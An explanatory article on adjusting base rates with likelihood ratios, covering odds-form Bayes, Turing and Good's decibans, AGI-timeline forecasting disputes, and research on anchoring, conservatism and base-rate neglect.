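# Adjusting a base rate with likelihood ratios for case-specific evidence

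## Base rates, odds and likelihood ratios

Adjusting a base rate with likelihood ratios is a way to estimate the probability of an outcome in a particular case. The forecaster starts from the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, and adjusts it for each relevant thing they know about the current case. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines the size of each adjustment. Doctors reason this way when they read test results, and so do some forecasters of elections, wars and new technologies.

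The set of past cases behind a base rate is the reference class, and a different class gives a different base rate. Alan Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), written during the Second World War and typeset much later, uses Hitler as an example. If 20% of men live to 70 and we know only that Hitler is a man, the probability that he will live to 70 is 0.2. Once we know that he is 52, it rises to about 0.5, because half of the men who reach 52 go on to reach 70. I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* describes the same difficulty in criminal trials. An accused person has a tiny initial probability of guilt as a random member of the world's population, and a much larger one as a resident of the village where the crime took place.

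The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterward. The prior usually comes from a base rate, but if nobody has counted past cases, the forecaster has to guess.

### Odds, and the rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o). A probability of 1/2 means odds of 1 (or 1:1, "evens"), 2/3 means odds of 2, 9/10 means odds of 9, and 1/10 means odds of 1/9, usually written as 1:9. For rare events, the odds and the probability are nearly equal.

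Odds are worth the trouble because they make Bayes' theorem very short. Let H be the hypothesis, not-H its negation and E the evidence, and read "P(H | E)" as "the probability of H given E". The theorem then gives a posterior for each side:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Now divide the upper line by the lower. P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, cancels, which is convenient since it is often the hardest term to estimate. What remains is

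P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = ( P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) ) × ( P(H) / P(not-H) )

The left-hand side is the posterior odds and the last term is the prior odds. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In words:

**posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds**

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of a hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid it is. Evidence with any other ratio is diagnostic.

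The Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio when each hypothesis assigns the evidence one definite probability. Kass and Raftery (1995) stress in their review *Bayes Factors* that the factor does not depend on the prior odds. Two people can therefore disagree about the prior odds and still agree on the factor by which new evidence should multiply them.

Turing's figures for Hitler show that narrowing the reference class and applying a likelihood ratio can give the same probability. Among all men, the odds of reaching 70 are 1:4. Every man who reaches 70 has passed 52, but Turing's percentages imply that only a quarter of the men who die before 70 reach 52. The likelihood ratio for the fact "he is 52" is therefore 1 divided by 1/4, which is 4. Multiplying odds of 1:4 by 4 gives even odds, or a probability of 0.5, which is also the figure we get by looking up 52-year-olds directly.

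### A screening test

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Prediction and Odds* (2022) include a typical medical problem. A disease affects 0.5% of a population. A screening test misses 2% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of the people who don't. The problem is to find the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease.

The base rate of 0.5% gives prior odds of 0.005 / 0.995, or 1:199. A positive result has probability 0.98 if the patient is ill and 0.05 if not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 19.6:199, a little under 1:10, or a probability of about 9%.

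Many people find this result surprisingly low, but a head count gives the same answer. Among 100,000 people, 500 have the disease and 490 of them test positive. Of the 99,500 healthy people, 4,975 also test positive. So 490 of the 5,465 people who test positive have the disease, which is 9%. A positive result raises the probability eighteenfold, but from only 0.5%. At a specialist clinic where one in five patients has the disease, a positive result on the same test means odds of 19.6 × 1/4 = 4.9, or a probability of 83%, if the test's error rates hold up there.

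A negative result works the same way. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.95, about 0.021, and the probability of disease falls from 1 in 200 to roughly 1 in 9,500.

Real screening programmes produce similar numbers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of 22,673 screening mammograms, reports that radiologists recalled 3.1% of the women, or about 700, for further investigation. Recalls led to 115 cancer diagnoses, and another 15 women were diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that had looked unsuspicious. The base rate of cancer was therefore about 0.6%, and the likelihood ratio of a recall was roughly 35. About one in six recalled women had cancer.

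### The same evidence from different starting points

Suppose a piece of evidence is five times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The table applies this likelihood ratio of 5 to three priors.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | 5:99 | 4.8% | +3.8 |
| 20% | 1:4 | 5:4 | 55.6% | +35.6 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 5:1 | 83.3% | +33.3 |

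The evidence is identical in every row and always multiplies the odds by five, but the change in probability ranges from under 4 points to over 35. The change shrinks again near the top of the scale, where a prior of 95% rises only to 99%. The number of points a forecast should move in response to the same news therefore depends on the starting probability.

Adjusting a base rate by feel tends to go wrong because equal changes in probability can imply very different likelihood ratios. Suppose a forecaster starts with a base rate of 5%, notices that the present case looks unusual, and settles on 30% because it sounds about right. That may be a good estimate, but moving from odds of 1:19 to 3:7 implies a likelihood ratio of about 8, so it is fair to ask whether the evidence really is about eight times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The same 25-point increase from 50%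 to 75% implies a ratio of only 3, and from 80% it is impossible. Good used a series of equal steps ending in a probability of 1.15 to show that a difference between two probabilities is a bad measure of evidence.

The rule splits one vague judgment into two, the starting point and the strength of the evidence, so each can be criticized separately. It can't correct a poor ratio. Separating the judgments matters because people who revise by feel depart from the rule in both directions, revising too much or too little. Good thought a juror might often find it easier to judge the final odds directly, since the initial probability can be so hard to pin down. He advised splitting the evidence into pieces, judging the matter both directly and by calculation, and checking whether the answers agree.

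### Adding weights of evidence

When there are several pieces of evidence, the likelihood ratios multiply, and the posterior odds after one item become the prior odds for the next. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence, and Good wrote the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

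The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. With base 2 the unit is the bit, so a likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and a ratio of 1/2 is minus one bit. The value in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 is about 3, a ratio of 5 is about 7, and a ratio of 20 is about 13. Even odds are zero on either scale, and a hypothesis with a probability below 1/2 has negative log odds.

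In these units the three rows of the table above look alike. The evidence weighs 7 decibans, and it moves the forecaster from −20 to −13, from −6 to +1, or from 0 to +7. **The base rate is the starting point, and the sum of the weights of evidence is the size of the adjustment.**

Log odds also separate probabilities near 0 and 1 that look almost equal as percentages. Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* compares a fall from 11% to 10% with a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Each is a drop of about one percentage point, but the first takes about 0.15 bits of evidence and the second more than 13.

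Turing worked an example with three items, using statistics that he cheerfully described as "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds that a given dead man did so are 1:4, or −6 decibans. We then learn three things about him:

| Evidence | If heart failure | If another cause | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in his bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | +4.3 |
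| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | +3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | +10 |

The weights add up to 18.1 decibans. Added to the starting value of −6, they give about +12, which is odds of 16:1 or a probability of 94%. None of the three facts would have settled the question alone. We can add the weights only because Turing assumed conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether the man died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor doesn't change the probability that he died in his bed.

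### Turing and Good at Bletchley Park

Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traced the phrase "weight of evidence", in roughly this sense, to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and noted that the statistician Harold Jeffreys knew the odds form of Bayes' theorem by 1939. Turing seems to have worked out the odds form independently, and when Good told him that it was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, he replied, "I suppose so".

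I. J. Good became Turing's statistical assistant in 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where they worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, the key to the attack was a statistical procedure for identifying one of the machine's three wheels, which spared the codebreakers a search through all 336 wheel orders. Clerks entered scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so the procedure was called "Banburismus", a weight of evidence of one power of ten was called a "ban", and a tenth of that was called a "deciban". Good estimated that a deciban, which raises a probability of 50% to about 56%, is roughly the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human judgment can detect.

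One of Turing's illustrations shows how evidence can overcome a very low prior. Three messages in an unfamiliar cipher all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th, which might be a rule of the cipher. Turing had no base rate to look up, so he guessed a probability of 1/500 that such a rule exists at all, 1/15 that it concerns those two positions, and 1/676 that the pair is VG. The product is about 1 in 5 million, or −67 decibans. If there is no rule and the letters are random, each message has a 1 in 676 chance of showing VG there, so each one adds 28.3 decibans. The three messages bring the total to about +18 decibans, or odds of 60:1 in favour of the rule.

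Turing immediately called the argument "to some extent fallacious". He had compared the rule only with pure chance, but the rule could be false in other ways. For instance, VG might be the enciphered form of a common pair such as TH, which would make the repetition much less of a coincidence and the likelihood ratio much smaller.

The work stayed secret for decades. When Good published *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1950, he credited Turing with the unit, but Zabell points out that Good avoided the word "ban" and described the unit as borrowed from the decibels of acoustics.

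### Words for the strength of evidence

Several authors have attached words to ranges of the ratio. Kass and Raftery give this version of a scale by Jeffreys, here with decibans added:

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | 0 to 5 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10 | 5 to 10 | Substantial |
| 10 to 100 | 10 to 20 | Strong |
| Over 100 | Over 20 | Decisive |

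The labels are conventions. Kass and Raftery call them "a rough descriptive statement" about standards of evidence in science, and they propose a second scale on which "strong" begins at 20. A ratio of 12 is therefore "strong" on the first scale but "positive" on the second. Forensic scientists have their own verbal scales. Kass and Raftery also cite the view that no one should be convicted on forensic evidence alone unless the posterior odds of guilt are at least 1,000.

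Labels such as "strong" and "decisive" describe the evidence, but they are also easy to mistake for conclusions about the hypothesis. The MIT screening test has a likelihood ratio of 19.6, which counts as "strong" evidence, yet a patient who tests positive probably does not have the disease. Arbital gives a more extreme example, an HIV screening test with a likelihood ratio of about 500, well into the "decisive" range. Among blood donors, 1 in 100,000 of whom carried the virus, a positive result raised the probability of infection to only about 0.5%.

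## Deciding what counts as new evidence

In the screening example, a patient has the disease or doesn't, the result is positive or negative, and trials of the test supply both error rates. Forecasters of politics or technology have to define the outcome and the evidence themselves, then estimate how likely that evidence would be with and without the outcome. Their definitions can change the likelihood ratio more than the care they take in estimating it.

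### The hypothesis and its date

A likelihood ratio requires a hypothesis that will turn out either true or false. "Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming" is too vague, but people can check "AGI will exist by the end of 2036" when that date arrives. AGI here means software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, though people may still disagree about what counts as "virtually any".

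The date in a forecast matters as much as its definition of AGI. A year of unusually fast progress is much more probable if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it never arrives, but hardly more probable than if it arrives in 2038. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which alternatives the hypothesis is compared with.

### What "false" includes

If AGI does not arrive by the date, it may arrive a few years later, many decades later or never, and the evidence has its own probability in each case. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is if AGI does not arrive by the date.

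Suppose a piece of evidence has probability 0.7 if AGI comes by the date, 0.5 if it comes somewhat later, and 0.1 if it comes much later or never. The forecaster thinks that if AGI misses the date, there is a 30% chance it comes somewhat later and a 70% chance it comes much later or never. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, and the ratio is 0.7 / 0.22, or about 3.2. A forecaster who considers only the case where AGI never comes divides 0.7 by 0.1 and gets 7. With a prior of 10%, a ratio of 7 gives a posterior of 44%, while the correct ratio gives 26%.

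Treating the three futures separately, as the table does, gives the same 26%. Each future's prior is multiplied by the probability of the evidence in that future, and the product is divided by the sum of all three products, 0.268.

| Future | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the date | 10% | 0.7 | 0.070 | 26% |
| Somewhat later | 27% | 0.5 | 0.135 | 50% |
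| Much later or never | 63% | 0.1 | 0.063 | 24% |

The evidence raises the probability of "somewhat later" by more percentage points than that of "by the date", which a forecaster who looks only at the hypothesis can easily miss. If the forecaster extends the deadline so that "somewhat later" also counts as success, the likelihood ratio for the same evidence rises to about 5.5.

Kass and Raftery's point that the factor does not depend on the prior odds holds only in part. Raising the 10% prior leaves the ratio at 3.2 as long as the 30:70 split stays the same. But the split is itself a prior judgment, so two forecasters can agree on how probable the evidence is in every future and still disagree about its strength. A forecaster who prefers a 60:40 split gets a ratio of only 2.1 from the same three probabilities.

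The split also changes as evidence comes in. After the first item, "somewhat later" makes up 68% of the alternative instead of 30%. A second item with the same three probabilities, and independent of the first within each future, has a ratio of only 1.9. Together, the two items multiply the odds by about 6, not the 10 you would get by squaring the first item's ratio of 3.2. The second item adds less because the first has already made "never" much less likely, and this kind of evidence does little to separate AGI by the date from AGI soon afterward.

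### Facts already in the prior

In Turing's Hitler example, a forecaster can narrow the reference class to 52-year-olds or apply the likelihood ratio of 4 for being 52, but not both. A 52-year-old man has even odds of reaching 70, and multiplying those odds by 4 gives 80%, which is wrong because it counts his age twice. Every man in that reference class has reached 52, whether or not he goes on to reach 70, so within that class being 52 has a likelihood ratio of 1.

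Both probabilities in a likelihood ratio must hold within the reference class behind the prior. This rule is easy to break when a fact has already been used to choose the class. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 building projects ran over budget, and that inexperienced contractors handled 180 of those 400 and 120 of the other 600. A forecaster whose project has an inexperienced contractor sensibly takes the 300 projects with such contractors as the reference class and finds that 60% ran over. Later, the forecaster lists the inexperienced contractor as a special feature of the case and multiplies the odds by the ratio for that fact, 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25. The estimate rises to 77%, though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

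If the base rate comes from projects with inexperienced contractors, the forecaster can use facts that vary among those projects, such as a site survey that found bad soil, as long as the likelihood ratio also describes projects with inexperienced contractors.

A borrowed prior also needs checking for evidence it already reflects. Someone who starts from an expert survey and then raises the estimate because of a result the experts had already read about has counted that result twice. Likewise, if a prior for AGI already reflects decades of failure to build it, those decades are not a reason to lower the prior again. It helps to write down the date of the prior and the facts that went into it.

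### What to expect before the evidence arrives

The probability of a hypothesis must equal the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Each product on the right is the probability that H is true and the evidence comes out that way. Since the evidence must come out one way or the other, the two products add up to P(H). In the MIT screening problem, a patient has a 5.5% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability of disease to 9%, and a 94.5% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to about 0.01%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is the original 0.5%.

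Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that someone confident in a theory should gain only a little confidence when its prediction comes true but lose a lot when it fails. Suppose a company has a 0.9 probability of launching a product this year if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false, and the prior is 50%. A launch has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and raises the probability of the hypothesis to 64%. If the year ends without a launch, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and the probability falls to 17%. The forecaster expects a launch with probability 0.7, so the expected probability of the hypothesis at the end of the year is 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 17%, which equals the prior of 50%.

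An expected event that fails to happen is also evidence, and it is stronger the more the hypothesis led us to expect the event. If a launch had probability 0.1 under the hypothesis and 0.02 otherwise, seeing one would multiply the odds by 5, but seeing none would lower them only slightly, by a factor of 0.92. Forecasters tend to record the launches and skip the years without one, which biases the final odds upward even if every recorded ratio is right.

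E and not-E cannot both favour the same hypothesis. If E is more probable when H is true than when H is false, then not-E must be less probable when H is true, because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each case. Yudkowsky's example is the *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631, in which the priest Friedrich Spee described how courts condemned accused witches. The courts treated an evil life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, since witches supposedly tried to appear virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof. Someone who watched a single trial would hear only one argument from each pair and could miss the contradiction, so it helps to write down beforehand how each possible result would change the forecast.

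The equation also implies that today's forecast is too low if the forecaster expects next year's to be higher on average. People in fast-moving fields often make this mistake by leaving a forecast unchanged even though they expect to raise it next year.

### Using all of the evidence

The same discipline applies to lists of considerations. If six facts each favour a hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and six others each count against it with a ratio of 2/3, together they cancel exactly. A forecaster with a prior of 10% who lists only the six favourable facts multiplies the odds by 11.4 and reports 56%, even if every ratio on the list is sound.

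A list of evidence can also be lopsided against a hypothesis. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to an AGI forecast that multiplied a series of numbers, including 0.7 for the prospect of war. He read the war factor as a consideration that lengthens timelines, rather than a separate event like the others, and he thought it would make sense to list considerations that shorten timelines as well. He agreed that disruptions tend to slow technology down, but added that they also tend to raise tiny probabilities because they add uncertainty.

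### Ruling out one scenario

When evidence rules out one possibility, scaling up the probabilities of the remaining ones in proportion is correct only if the evidence was equally probable under each of them.

In the Monty Hall puzzle, deleting the opened door and rescaling the other probabilities gives the wrong answer. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a door that hides a goat and that the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two. Suppose he opens door 3. He does so with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2. The evidence is twice as probable if the car is behind door 2, so door 2 has probability 2/3. Deleting door 3 and rescaling would give doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. That would be correct if the host had opened one of the other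 two doors blindly and happened to find a goat, because the evidence would then be equally probable whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the error to a "naive space", a list of possibilities that leaves out how the information reached us. Ordinary updating works once the list includes the procedure that produced the information, though they warn that its probabilities are not always clear. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) credits Heitjan and Rubin with the exact condition under which it is safe to simply delete the possibilities that the information rules out. The condition, called "coarsening at random", requires that every possibility compatible with a report was equally likely to produce it. Grünwald and Halpern find that it holds "rather infrequently".

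### The dispute over 12 orders of magnitude

An argument about AI timelines on the forum LessWrong depended on what counts as new evidence. In his post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people could build with the algorithms of 2020 and a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs") more computing power. He then asked how likely the results were to include transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution.

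Kokotajlo did not expect anyone to have that much computing power soon. He was addressing a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had given a probability distribution for the number of extra orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computing power that transformative AI would need, given 2020 knowledge. She gave a 50% chance that 12 or fewer would be enough. In the comments on *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo explained that a reader who found his scenarios convincing might raise that to 80%. If the extra 30 points followed the shape of Cotra's distribution, some of them would go to small numbers of OOMs, and the median date for transformative AI would fall in the late 2030s.

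One reviewer saw no reason why learning how to make something for 10^12 dollars should make us more confident that 10^6 dollars would be enough. Kokotajlo answered with an example. You hear that a town is building a bridge, and your guesses about how much steel it needs run from a hundred tons to a billion. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You drop the highest guesses and spread their probability over all the others, including the lowest. The reviewer accepted that an update works this way, but had been thinking of several separate routes to transformative AI, each with its own distribution.

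Another commenter turned this into a counterexample with two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 start with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Proportional scaling raises the probability of a score of 1 to 67%, but it should stay at 50%, because the second coin has no bearing on the first. Kokotajlo pointed out that Bayes' rule gives 50%, since heads on the second coin has probability 1/2 given a score of 1 and probability 1 given a score of 2.

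By then Kokotajlo and the commenter agreed on the rule but disagreed about the likelihoods. Kokotajlo sketched what he took the commenter's view to be, and some invented numbers show its effect. Say there is a 30% chance that new ideas arrive soon, in which case fewer than 7 OOMs are enough. If they don't arrive, 7 to 12 are enough if current methods scale, and more than 12 are needed if they don't. Current methods have a 50% chance of scaling, independent of whether new ideas arrive. That puts 30% below 7, 35% between 7 and 12, and 35% above 12. Now suppose Kokotajlo's scenarios persuade you that current methods do scale. Everything above 12 moves to the middle range, and the lowest range stays at 30% because the chance of new ideas hasn't changed. Proportional scaling would wrongly raise the lowest range to 46%.

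Kokotajlo replied that scaling could succeed at any number of orders of magnitude (OOMs), starting from one. He thought he could have written similar posts about 9 or 6 OOMs that would have been only somewhat less plausible, so a reader who is 80% confident that 12 would be enough should be at least 50% confident in 9 and perhaps 25% in 6. He also thought it overconfident to find 11 OOMs far more likely than 13. These are reasons to doubt a distribution with a sharp peak just below 12, whether or not proportional scaling is valid. He conceded that his choice to write about 12 OOMs rather than 6 was itself some evidence that 6 would not be enough, much as the host's choice of door in the Monty Hall problem is evidence about where the car is.

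The commenter concluded that the correct change for small numbers of OOMs lay somewhere between proportional scaling and no change, but did not know where. About 80% of the commenter's probability for fewer than 4 OOMs came from powerful combinations of effects that nobody had yet thought of. Kokotajlo's scenarios relied on straightforward methods, so they should affect only the other 20%. But a forecaster who expects transformative AI at fewer than 4 OOMs to come from ordinary scaling has good reason to raise the probability for that range roughly in proportion.

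## How far people move from a starting estimate

Anchoring, conservatism and base-rate neglect are different mistakes and do not all go in the same direction, although research on how people revise a starting estimate is often summarized as "people adjust too little." Anchoring means that an estimate is too close to a number the person started from, even if that number was irrelevant. Conservatism means changing a probability in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. Base-rate neglect means giving the prior less weight than the rule requires, so a person who neglects a low base rate usually ends up too far from it.

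Suppose a base rate is 10% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the correct posterior is 50%. A forecaster who says 75% may well have neglected the base rate. One who says 25% may have started at 10% and adjusted too little, or may have thought the evidence weaker than it is. Experimenters can't tell which from the answer alone, so they have to control both the starting point and the strength of the evidence.

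### Anchors

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 while participants watched. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

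Tversky and Kahneman also gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, knew the full product had to be larger, and did not raise their estimate nearly enough.

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied starting points that people produce for themselves. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from that of water and work downward, knowing that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they found that people tend to stop at the first value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to keep searching. If anything from −40°C to −10°C seems plausible, the answer will be close to −10°C.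 In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), they reported that payments and warnings made people move further from their own starting points but not from numbers supplied by the experimenter.

That result suggested that people don't adjust from a supplied number at all. Perhaps comparing the United Nations figure with 65 instead brings to mind facts that fit a high percentage. Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson offered a different explanation in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010). People often don't know whether the truth lies above or below a supplied number, so when they try harder, some decide they have already gone too far and move back. When participants were sure of the direction, incentives increased the distance between the anchor and the final estimate, whether the anchor was supplied or their own.

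### Whether a base rate is an anchor

Adjusting an estimate from a base rate resembles the vodka problem, but the result should be judged by a different standard. The number on a wheel has no bearing on the United Nations, so any effect it has on an estimate is a mistake. A base rate is information about the case, and a forecaster who knows nothing else should not move from it at all. A final estimate is too close to the base rate only if the likelihood ratio justifies a larger adjustment, and the anchoring experiments don't include a likelihood ratio.

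The psychology of adjustment may still apply to forecasting. Forecasters usually choose the base rate themselves, and they often know whether the outcome is more or less likely than average in the present case. Based on Simmons and colleagues' findings, extra effort should then move them further from the base rate. It will do less for a forecaster who can't tell whether the special features of the case make the outcome more or less likely.

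Forecasters may also count the base rate twice. If seeing a base rate of 5% brings to mind reasons why the outcome is unlikely, those reasons may lower the forecaster's estimate of the likelihood ratio. The forecaster will then multiply a low prior by a ratio that is already too low. This is a guess about how anchoring would affect such a forecast, and none of the experiments above tested it.

### Conservatism and bags of poker chips

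In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his student Larry Phillips began to study how people update probabilities, using problems with a calculable answer. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review by Benjamin (2018), quotes a hypothetical example from Edwards in 1968. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Edwards wrote that most people intuitively put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the correct figure is 97%.

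Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and each blue chip 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips multiply even odds by (7/3)^4, or about 30. An answer of 70% corresponds to odds of 7:3, which would be correct after a single red chip.

Researchers ran dozens of these experiments, mostly between 1964 and 1973, and drew the chips in front of the participants. Conservatism was by far the most common error. Edwards turned to designing computer programs that would apply Bayes' theorem to people's own priors and likelihood judgments. The CIA also tried this approach on warnings of war.

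Conservatism gets worse as the sample grows. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments from 1972, which Benjamin describes, two-thirds of the cards in deck A carry one mark and two-thirds of the cards in deck B carry another. Separate groups of participants judged the probability of deck A after different draws:

| Cards favouring A and B | Correct probability of A | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
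| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% |

The participants seem to have judged by the proportion of cards, which is two-thirds in every row. When the two decks mirror each other in this way, the strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two counts, so two cards out of two favour deck A as strongly as 51 out of 100. Other experiments have found a milder version of the same mistake, in which sample size affected the answers somewhat, but much less than it should have.

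### Separate weights for the evidence and the prior

In the chip problems both urns are equally likely at the start, so the prior odds are 1 and neglecting them does no harm. To study both mistakes at once, researchers vary the prior too and fit an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log (posterior odds) = c × log (likelihood ratio) + d × log (prior odds)

When c and d both equal 1, the equation is Bayes' rule. If c is below 1, people treat the evidence as weaker than it is, which Benjamin calls "underinference". A value of d below 1 represents base-rate neglect. Without the logarithms, the equation raises the likelihood ratio to the power c and the prior odds to the power d, then multiplies them.

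The two weights are separate, so people can be conservative about evidence and also neglect base rates, and the two errors can cancel. In the earlier example, with a 10% base rate and a likelihood ratio of 9, a forecaster whose c and d are both 0.5 turns prior odds of 1:9 into 1:3 and the ratio of 9 into 3. The result is even odds, which is correct. With c at 0.5 and d at 1, the answer would be 25%, and with c at 1 and d at 0.5, it would be 75%.

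Benjamin estimated c, the weight people give the evidence, from problems with equal priors in 16 papers, because the prior term drops out when the prior odds are 1. The average was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. The low averages partly reflect the large samples in many of the problems. In problems with a single draw, the average was 0.70, or 0.86 when people were paid for accuracy. A likelihood ratio of 10 would count as 1.6 at a weight of 0.20 and as 7.2 at a weight of 0.86.

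To estimate the weight people give the prior, Benjamin added problems with unequal priors and allowed for the errors people make with the evidence. The weight was 0.60 overall and 0.43 in the experiments that paid participants. At those weights, a forecaster with a base rate of 5% would treat it as 15% or 22%. In five of seven individual experiments that varied the prior, people gave it too little weight, and in the other two they gave it too much.

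A well-known problem by Kahneman and Tversky shows an extreme case of base-rate neglect. In a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The prior odds of blue are 3:17 and the witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the posterior odds are 12:17, a probability of 41%. The most common answer is 80%, the witness's accuracy, which gives the base rate no weight.

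People give too much weight to a random number on a wheel and too little to a relevant base rate. The difference may depend on which number they start from. In the taxi problem, many people seem to start from the witness's 80% and not correct it for the share of taxis that are blue. A forecaster who writes down the base rate first may instead adjust too little for the case-specific evidence.

Benjamin uses c and d only to describe people's answers, and does not claim that people have fixed values of them. The estimates also depend on which other errors the researcher's model includes. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, asked people to guess the percentage of red balls in an urn and to report a whole distribution of beliefs before and after a second set of draws. When the model allowed only for misweighting the evidence and the prior, participants on average gave too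 much weight to the evidence and too little to the prior. When it also allowed for errors such as wishful thinking and overreacting to streaks, only base-rate neglect remained in the average. Individuals varied widely, and their most common error was reading too much into a run of balls of the same colour.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

The chip experiments mostly used strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that in earlier studies with a single draw from one of two mirror-image urns, the draw had at least a 60% chance of pointing to the right urn, which is a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5. Much of the news a forecaster reads is weaker evidence than that.

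A 1992 experiment by Griffin and Tversky suggested that people's estimates are slightly too high when evidence is weak and too low when it is stronger. People judged which of two sources a sample came from. When the sources produced a given result 60% and 50% of the time, a sample was weak evidence for either one. The median answers for four different samples were 55%, 66%, 75% and 85%, slightly above the correct 54%, 64%, 72% and 80%. When the rates were 60% and 25%, the median answers rose only to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, while the correct ones were between 95% and 99.9%.

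Augenblick and colleagues tested the idea online with 500 people. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability, and participants saw the suit of one card from it. One deck had more diamonds and the other had correspondingly more spades. The numbers varied, so the chance that a card pointed to the right deck ranged from about 50.5% to 95%. Participants then estimated the probability that the card came from each deck, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus.

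Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but they treated very weak cards as more than twice as strong as they were and very strong cards as only about two-thirds as strong. They overreacted to cards that were less than 64% likely to be right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, or 2.5 decibans) and underreacted to stronger ones. On the researchers' fitted curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 55% moves them to about 56.5%, and a card that should move them to 90% moves them to about 83%.

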